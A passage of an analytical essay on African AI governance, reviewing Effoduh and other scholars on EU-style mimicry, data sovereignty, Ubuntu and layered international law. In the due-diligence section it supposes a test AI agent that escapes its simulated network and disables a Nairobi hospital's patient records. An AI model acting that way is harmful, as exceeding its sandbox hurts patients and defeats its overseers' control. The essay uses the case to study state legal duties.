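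Kenya and Ethiopia are clearer examples, since both have draft laws that follow the EU's risk-based approach. Yilma and Wodajo report that Ethiopia's bill bans certain systems, as the EU Act does, and sets out the regulatory powers of the Ethiopian AI Institute. The institute's existing mandate includes developing and selling AI products. A clause that works reasonably well under an independent European regulator could, in Ethiopia, let a state body regulate its own competitors.

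### When borrowing helps

In The Conversation's *AI regulation in Africa* (2026), Yilma and Mutung'u are concerned that African governments copy European laws written for well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights, and then fail to enforce them. Many African countries have data protection laws but no working authority to apply them. Yilma and Mutung'u do not consider the European approach inherently a problem.

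A borrowed law can reduce a foreign company's power when someone enforces it. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 draws heavily on European law. Worldcoin, an American-run project, scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency. It breached the Act several times, according to research by Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczynska that Yilma and Wodajo summarise. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected. It is hard to describe this as subordination, because Kenyans used a largely European rule to assert control over Kenyan data.

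Refusing to copy foreign rules wouldn't end dependence either. TechTrendsKE's *Nigeria steps into AI regulation* describes a "regulatory gravity" in which companies build one product to satisfy their largest markets and sell it everywhere. A bank in Nairobi that buys a foreign model gets one designed to meet EU rules, whatever laws Kenya's parliament passes. Dependence on foreign technology may therefore be more a cause of the copying than a result of it. Effoduh could fairly reply that copying still does harm, because it takes up the time of the few officials who might have drafted something better.

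Effoduh's own 2024 article borrows well from the EU. It uses the EU's risk categories but moves policing, education and hiring into the prohibited one because of a local problem, missing data, so a government can lift the ban once the data exists. Yilma and Mutung'u similarly want governments to consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare until they have better rules. That could harm patients, because Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI to screen for tuberculosis and cervical cancer, and some people might otherwise get no screening.

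### Data sovereignty and the state

Effoduh and Mudeyi compare data to oil and want international law to recognise data sovereignty, just as newly independent states once claimed control of their natural resources. The comparison is imperfect because a company that copies a dataset leaves the original behind, but people still lose privacy and a share of the profit.

Some of the essay's examples are also weaker than they look. It says that the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation requires certain data to stay in the country, but that 2019 regulation restricted transfers abroad without requiring local storage. The local hosting rules come from NITDA's separate guidelines on Nigerian content in technology. Commbox's *Toward AI Governance Alignment in Africa, Middle East, and Türkiye (AMET) Region* notes that agencies differ in how they enforce local-content guidelines in public procurement. The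 essay also claims that local storage ensures that Nigerians benefit from the data, but a foreign company can own the server and keep the profit. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) addresses profit more directly by proposing regional computing hubs and communal data trusts.

Another example is Free Basics, through which Facebook offered a limited set of websites without data charges. The essay calls it a data-harvesting operation and says that investment treaties often limit African governments' ability to regulate such companies. Facebook could indeed collect information about what people used, because the traffic passed through its servers. But the essay overstates the effect of the treaties. They let foreign investors seek compensation, which may deter governments from regulating, but they do not generally forbid new laws, and most AU members have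 passed data protection laws.

Egypt has had an investment treaty with the United States since 1992, yet Free Basics shut down there in December 2015. Reuters later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government had blocked the service because Facebook would not let it spy on users. If so, the government used its authority over a foreign platform to try to spy on its own citizens.

Effoduh and Mudeyi acknowledge that AI surveillance in Africa serves "domestic elites" as well as foreign powers. In *Rethinking Norm-Setting in Africa's Digital Present*, Junck (2026) describes heightened surveillance of activists in Kenya and warns of legal loopholes for surveillance in the name of security. Morocco's plans for sovereign computing include a huge data centre at Dakhla, in Western Sahara, which the UN still lists as a non-self-governing territory. A Sahrawi who wants independence is unlikely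 to see that as control over her own data.

The African Charter offers a better model. It gives control of natural resources to peoples, who must exercise it "in the exclusive interest of the people". In 2001 the African Commission found that Nigeria's government had violated this provision by letting an oil consortium, in which the state company was a partner, devastate the Ogoni people's land. Nigeria's sovereignty over its oil had not protected them. If data sovereignty followed the Charter's model, a community could bring a case against its own government for selling or misusing the community's data. Mutung'u and colleagues similarly conclude from Worldcoin that a state's authority over data comes from its duty to protect individuals' rights.

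### The dispute over Ubuntu

Effoduh looks to African philosophical traditions, especially Ubuntu, to give epistemic sovereignty some content. Yilma objects that Ubuntu offers no clear, coherent and practicable framework for AI. A developer can't work out what to build from the Ubuntu saying that a person is a person through others. Scholars add values such as solidarity and consensus, but these are vague and not especially African. Ubuntu is also most prominent in southern Africa, and philosophers often define "African ethics" in a way that excludes North Africa. Yilma examined national AI strategies from Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda and found traces of Ubuntu only in Benin's, which does not use the word.

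The geographical objection is awkward for Effoduh because Morocco is one of his cases. Since he calls for plural knowledge systems, he could answer that Morocco should draw on Islamic and Amazigh legal traditions. That answer seems right, but it makes Ubuntu one resource among many and a poor basis for continental rules.

Vagueness is a less serious problem, because "dignity" and "fairness" are vague too, and judges have given them content case by case. South African judges have done the same with Ubuntu, even though, as Yilma points out, the country's current constitution does not mention it. Several relied on it in 1995, when the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty. The court invoked it again in 2004, when it refused to let a city evict squatters whose problems the city had made little effort to hear.

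Ubuntu could also produce a definite rule for AI. Suppose a woman lets a lending app read the records of her chama, or savings group. The records also show when the other members paid. Data protection law gives each member rights over her own entries but gives the group itself no say. A rule based on Ubuntu might require the app to get the chama's agreement. A parliament could write that requirement into law, and a developer could build it into an app.

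Effoduh would have to do this kind of work to answer Yilma. According to Yilma and Wodajo, Nanjala Nyabola, writing in the same special section of *Science and Public Policy* as Effoduh, also criticises superficial uses of Ubuntu, but she recommends engaging more deeply with African philosophy.

### Adoption ahead of risk

Iluobe and Selvan instead argue that African governments put adopting AI ahead of managing its risks. Besides the thirteen national strategies, they read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten states and the AU. They rated the emphasis on development "high" in every strategy, but attention to safety "low" in six. Officials who discussed risks mostly meant near-term ones such as disinformation and biased algorithms. The ratings depend on the researchers' judgement and measure what governments say rather than what they do. Ugwumba (2026) goes further in *Why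 'Development' Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance*, arguing that "development" cannot function as regulation and that relying on it makes regulatory capture possible.

Most African states have no AI law at all, whereas we would expect many European-style laws if mimicry were the main problem. A government that faithfully copied the EU Act would also pay more attention to risk than those six strategies do. Mimicry fits the few states that are drafting laws, such as Kenya and Ethiopia, but more states have only written a plan for growth, which fits the rival diagnosis.

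Both diagnoses include dependence, which Iluobe and Selvan count among the long-term risks that governments neglect. They also note that Kenya's strategy lists "data colonialism" as a challenge, so criticism like Effoduh's already appears in at least one official document.

### Two readings of the Continental AI Strategy

Effoduh has interpreted the Continental AI Strategy in opposite ways. In 2025 he and Mudeyi called it "an act of defiance against digital coloniality", pointing to its support for local skills, African values and cooperation within the Global South. In the 2026 abstract he lists it as an example of mimicry and dependency "under the guise of digital sovereignty". The two interpretations are closer in time than their dates suggest, because the contributors to the special section presented their articles at a workshop in Zurich in June 2025.

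Yilma and Wodajo suggest that the strategy had a more mundane purpose, which was to support Africa's common position in UN talks on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that includes AI. The talks were under way in July 2024. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who then chaired the AU Commission, told ministers that the strategy and a companion document would "serve as advocacy instruments" for that position. The ministers asked member states to have their UN diplomats argue for the companion document's recommendations, and to promote the strategy in global discussions of AI. The AU had first raised the idea of a common position in 2019, but Yilma and Wodajo conclude that its drafters produced most of the text in a rush between April and July 2024.

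This helps explain how Effoduh could find both defiance and mimicry in it. Bold claims about Africa's place in the world are useful in a negotiating document, and workable law matters less. The document's section on regulation says that African governance will consider "emerging best practices", and lists the EU AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and a UK AI regulation as examples. At the time Canada had only a bill, which later lapsed, and the UK had no such regulation. The drafters would have noticed this if they had asked what each law could do for Africa, so the 2026 reading is better on this point.

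Still, the UN talks cannot have been the strategy's only purpose. Its plan runs to 2030 and it proposes a regional ethics board, neither of which would have helped much in negotiations that ended in September 2024. The UN compact's main commitments on AI were to an international scientific panel and a global dialogue, which left little room for African values. In April 2025 almost every AU member signed a declaration that endorsed an African AI scientific panel. Yilma and Wodajo see little new in the idea, since the panel would largely do the same job as the UN's. But its members would come from Africa and the diaspora and would study AI's risks and effects on the continent, so it might be worth having despite the overlap.

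## How international law should govern AI

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are mostly outside Africa, so even well-written African laws have limited power over them. In *The Architecture of Adaptation* (May 2026), Effoduh considers what international law can do and proposes layered governance, in which five kinds of oversight reinforce one another: human rights principles, periodic reviews of states, technical standards, coordination among regulators, and company commitments that outsiders audit. He rejects the "treaty fetish", the belief that only one comprehensive treaty would count as real AI governance.

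The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, gives his view some support. It opened for signature in September 2024 to European and non-European states, but no African state was among the first to sign. It excludes national defence and lets each party choose whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or deal with them by other means. It needed only five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, but it does not bind states that have not ratified it.

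Other legal scholars have moved away from the idea of a single treaty. *Global Minds, Local Governance* proposes several tiers of rules, with international cooperation on core issues and room for national differences. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) favours separate regimes for particular problems, such as autonomous weapons.

Critics of this kind of fragmentation worry that overlapping rules will contradict each other and that companies will follow the weakest. Effoduh's model assumes that the layers will support each other, but they won't do so automatically. For example, a technical standard might allow a facial recognition system that a human rights court would condemn. The model needs a rule for which prevails when they conflict, and the obvious choice is human rights law, because states have bound themselves to it and most technical standards are voluntary.

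### Nuclear, climate and aviation law

Effoduh looks for lessons in three older areas of international law. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Trained AI models would be harder for inspectors to track than uranium, because anyone who obtains a model can copy it. The treaty also let five states keep their weapons for the time being, and a TWAIL scholar would probably not want to repeat that arrangement for AI.

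Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each country sets its own target and reports its progress for review, with no penalty for missing the target. These terms led almost every state to join, but the United States has left twice.

Aviation has the best record of compliance. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how well states enforce them, but it can't ground an airline. Pressure to comply comes from the countries where airlines want to land. In 2010, for example, the United States accepted Nigeria's safety oversight as adequate, which allowed Nigerian airlines to fly there with their own aircraft. A government that neglects its inspectors can lose valuable routes.

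### How the five layers would work

For the AI ultrasound tool in Tanzania, whose developers were mostly foreign, the layer of human rights principles would set the aims. The women scanned with it have rights to health, equal treatment and a remedy if something goes wrong. Tanzania has already accepted these rights under the African Charter, so nobody would have to wait for a new treaty.

In the periodic reviews, Tanzania and the developers' home country would report every few years on how they supervise such tools, and other governments would question them. The UN Human Rights Council already reviews every member state's human rights record in this way.

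Technical standards would let engineers test whether a tool meets a principle such as equal treatment. A standard might require developers to publish error rates for each population on which clinics will use the tool. Regulators would share what they find. If Tanzania's medical regulator learned that the tool was misreading scans, it could warn its counterparts in Kenya and in the developers' home country, which would have more power over the company. Finally, the developers would promise to record and correct errors, and an independent auditor would check whether they did.

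Much depends on who writes the standard, because a mistake in it could still pass through every layer. If the standard didn't require tests on African women, the auditor could certify the tool, regulators elsewhere could accept the certificate, and the home country could report no problems.

### Common concern and due diligence

Effoduh also makes two proposals about states' legal duties. One is that international law should treat catastrophic AI risk as a "common concern of humankind", a phrase that states have used for climate change since 1992. A government could then no longer claim that the safety of its AI companies was purely a domestic matter, and Ghana could properly ask the United States or China how they supervise theirs. But the label doesn't specify what a state has to do, and global emissions have continued to rise since states applied it to climate change.

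Due diligence would give states a more definite duty. It requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. Because the duty is to make an effort, harm alone doesn't prove a breach. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied it in 2010 to a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, and again in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

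Suppose a company in a rich country is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, by having it break into simulated computer networks. Somebody leaves the test connected to the internet. The agent breaks into a real hospital in Nairobi and shuts down its patient records for three days. Kenya could bring a claim against the company's home state as follows:

1. Kenya shows that the intrusion came from that state and caused serious harm. The company has the logs, but in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 the ICJ let a victim state rely more freely on inference where another state's control of its territory kept direct proof out of reach.
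2. It shows that the home state knew of the danger or should have known, for instance because other companies had reported similar escapes.
3. The court considers what the state could reasonably have done. A rich country with expert regulators could have made companies isolate such tests and report accidents. The court would expect less of a poorer one.
4. It compares this with what the state actually did, both before the accident and after Kenya's warning.

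If the home state had required isolated tests, inspected them and stopped the agent within hours of Kenya's call, Kenya would probably lose, although the hospital might still be able to sue the company. If the home state's regulator had read three earlier reports and done nothing, Kenya would have a strong case for compensation.

Finding a court would be harder. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it in general. States also disagree about whether due diligence is binding online. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific due diligence rule for cyberspace, while the African Union treated due diligence as an obligation in a 2024 common position.

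An advisory opinion would be more realistic. The UN General Assembly can request one by a vote, without the consent of the states that host the leading developers. The climate opinion began with a campaign by Pacific law students, which Vanuatu took up. A similar opinion on AI would not be binding, but it could settle what governments must do to supervise dangerous tests.

### Three conditions for legitimacy

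The TWAIL objection is the most awkward for Effoduh because he shares its premises. If powerful states bent earlier treaties to their advantage, they could do the same with standards and audits. He replies that a legitimate system must meet three conditions: Global South countries genuinely participate in standards bodies, governance covers computing power and data, and regional instruments are full parts of the international order.

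In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) link exclusion from decision-making to inequalities in education and digital infrastructure. Even if invited, a ministry with two AI specialists can't easily send one to standards committee meetings for three years. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations for goods on relevant international standards, so a country that had no part in writing a standard for AI medical devices might later have to justify departing from it.

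Nuclear law offers a precedent for the condition on regional instruments. The Treaty of Pelindaba, in force since 2009, makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone and relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify compliance. An African AI treaty could add stricter duties while using international tests. The Continental AI Strategy can't impose such duties because it is not binding.

### Computing power, money and electricity

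Effoduh's condition on computing power would be the most expensive to meet. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* cites a study of African data scientists who use Zindi, a platform for data science competitions. Only 1% had their own graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Another 4% paid for cloud access, mostly with no more than $1,000 a month to spend, and the remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools. The study estimated that $1,000 a month bought about two hours a day on an older Nvidia chip. That is more than $16 an hour, well above the usual rental price for one such chip, so $1,000 should buy more time than the study estimated, though this would not help the 95% who rely on laptops or free tools.

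Effoduh contributed to a report on how to narrow this gap for the Centre for the Governance of AI, although he was not one of its three primary authors. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems and the profits. States could pool computers, as European countries did with particle physics equipment at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. A fund that owned shares in AI companies could pay dividends internationally, which would give recipients the most freedom over how to spend their share but not the ability to build AI.

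According to Dennis and colleagues, one advantage of cloud computing is that providers can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. This is also the main danger for the recipient. A Kenyan university that runs its medical models on subsidised American servers could lose access if the two governments fell out. Dennis and colleagues warn that withdrawn benefits could leave a country more vulnerable than before.

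Open-weight models avoid part of the problem because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that nobody can take back. According to Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary of the report, people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. But developers also can't recall a published model that turns out to help people make weapons. Effoduh supports both open-weight strategies and stronger international action on catastrophic risk, so he needs a test for which models are too dangerous to release.

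His support for open weights comes from *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024), which treats access to AI as a matter of legal duty. (The journal volume is dated 2024, but the article cites web pages visited in November 2025.) The article bases this duty on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which commits states to international cooperation and recognises everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. It proposes four tests of whether an arrangement is just: who benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards and whether the arrangement builds local capacity.

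The tests are useful for judging a particular project. Effoduh and colleagues cite reports that data centres are straining the water supply in Lagos. A new data centre there serving mainly foreign customers would do badly on costs and benefits, even if it employed some Nigerian engineers. But the covenant is a weak basis for claims between states, because the United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, and it does not fix how much any rich country must give.

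They also point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported training a leading model for about $6 million, as a sign that poorer countries may find it easier to compete. That sum covered only the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or chip purchases. Most African teams would do better to adapt an existing open model, which costs far less.

Lack of electricity is another constraint. In *Africa's Energy Poverty in An Artificial Intelligence (AI) World*, Effoduh (2024) wrote that about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa had no electricity. AFREC, the African Union's energy commission, gives a newer estimate of over 560 million for the whole continent in *Africa Sustainable Development Goal 7* (2025). The share of Africans with access rose from 51% in 2017 to 61% in 2023.

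Effoduh notes that training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, used nearly 1,300 megawatt-hours, about as much as 130 American homes use in a year. A data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts would use that much in 13 hours. In a year it would use about 876,000 megawatt-hours, roughly as much as six million Nigerians now use. His figures for individual queries are out of date. He cites 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request, but in 2025 OpenAI's chief executive put the average at 0.34.

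Effoduh, Eze and Ufot suggest that a technology company and a government could build a solar plant for both a data centre and the local community, so that the two don't have to compete for power. The company would be a reliable customer, which would make it easier to borrow money for the plant. They also favour blended finance, in which public or charitable funds absorb some of the risk so that private investors will lend. The cost of bringing electricity to everyone by 2030 is uncertain. One of Effoduh's two articles cites an estimate of $25 billion a year for Africa, and the other cites $50 billion a year in a discussion of sub-Saharan Africa.

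### What would make developers comply

Realists in international relations hold that powerful states obey international rules only when it suits them. Advocates of layered governance can reasonably reply that, for ordinary products, a company would rather pass one test that forty countries accept than forty different tests. This reply is less persuasive for the most advanced models, because a developer or government may expect to gain more from getting ahead than from following a common standard.

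*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a certification scheme by Trager and others that is the closest counterpart to aviation's closed routes. An international body would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This could work if the countries with the leading developers joined. If the United States stayed out, members would have to stop buying American AI, and a Nairobi hospital that depended on it would probably suffer more than the seller.

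African states would have more influence if they acted together. Effoduh and Mudeyi suggested using the African Continental Free Trade Area and trade agreements with Europe to gain a say in AI rules. The area's members could agree to buy AI for public services only from companies that accept independent audits. Developers might still refuse, since several already do without users in China and Russia. But government contracts would give them a reason to accept, and the condition would not cut off anyone's existing access.

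Dennis and colleagues also raise the possibility of sharing AI's benefits only with countries that adopt common safety standards. This would put pressure on the wrong countries. Kenya could lose its cloud computing for breaking a rule, but the countries that provide it would face no such penalty, even though the greatest risks arise there. It would also give the providers a new way to impose their own rules on Africa.

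Reviews without penalties are unlikely to restrain the leading developers either. The United States stayed away from its scheduled review at the UN Human Rights Council in November 2025, and many state reports to the African Commission are overdue. Reviews can still help campaigners and courts by putting a government's promises on record, as Effoduh knows from his work on the ECOWAS Court.

### The UN panel and the safety institutes

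The existing international bodies mostly gather and share information. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report each year on AI's risks and opportunities, and a global dialogue in which governments discuss AI policy. It scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can order a state or company to do anything. Rondeaux (2026), in *AI Has a New Global Referee*, saw the new panel as a sign that governments were still early in the conversation.

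National AI safety institutes are closer to the technology, because some of them test models. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Kenya and others formed an international network of these institutes, with Kenya as the only African member. The next year Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) proposes that the British and American institutes share evaluation tools, test results and research plans with the rest of the network. This would suit Effoduh's layer of coordination among regulators, but many of the institutes are not regulators and cannot stop a model's release.

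Kenya can't represent the whole continent in such a network. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, runs an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. Its paper *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages and an annual African Union forum. The tests would be the best place to start, since they need little diplomatic agreement and could reveal failures that English-language tests miss. Every other institute would want to know if an African one found that a model refused a dangerous request in English but answered it in Hausa.

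### Military AI

Effoduh does not appear to have written at length about military AI, and most of the new institutions, including the Council of Europe convention and the UN panel and dialogue, do not cover it. This is a serious gap for Africa. In *Artificial intelligence, surveillance and war crimes in Africa*, Kayuni (2026) describes the growing use of facial recognition, drones and predictive software in African armed conflicts, and asks who is responsible when these tools contribute to a crime. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* lists lethal autonomous weapons among the subjects on which Africa would gain most from global rules.

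Layered governance suits military AI poorly because armies won't publish their targeting systems' error rates or let outside auditors inspect the systems. A narrow treaty that bans certain weapons may work better than standards and reviews. Campaigners won such a treaty on landmines, although the United States, China and Russia never joined it.

### From a UN treaty to layered governance

In 2025 Effoduh and Mudeyi wanted a UN treaty that would "actively redistribute authority over AI governance". They wrote that the UN had recently called for an international AI treaty, but this claim seems to be mistaken. The Global Digital Compact of 2024 is not legally binding, and the Secretary-General's best-known call for a binding agreement concerned autonomous weapons.

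By May 2026 Effoduh no longer relied on a single treaty to govern AI. He had also made catastrophic risk central, whereas in the 2025 essay he complained that the "moral anxieties of the Global North" dominated AI ethics. The shift was probably less sudden than the dates suggest. His chapter calling for a universal AI convention appeared in February 2026, but book chapters often take a year or more to publish. A convention could also still be part of the layered model, which allows treaties as long as governance doesn't depend on just one.

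Effoduh still wants to give the Global South more authority. He and Mudeyi had already called for fair representation in the bodies that set AI standards, which is now one of his conditions for legitimacy. The newer plan is easier to start because African regulators can share test results and governments can change their purchasing rules without the consent of the United States or China. Redistributing computing power or decisions about the most advanced models would still require agreement from the states that control them.
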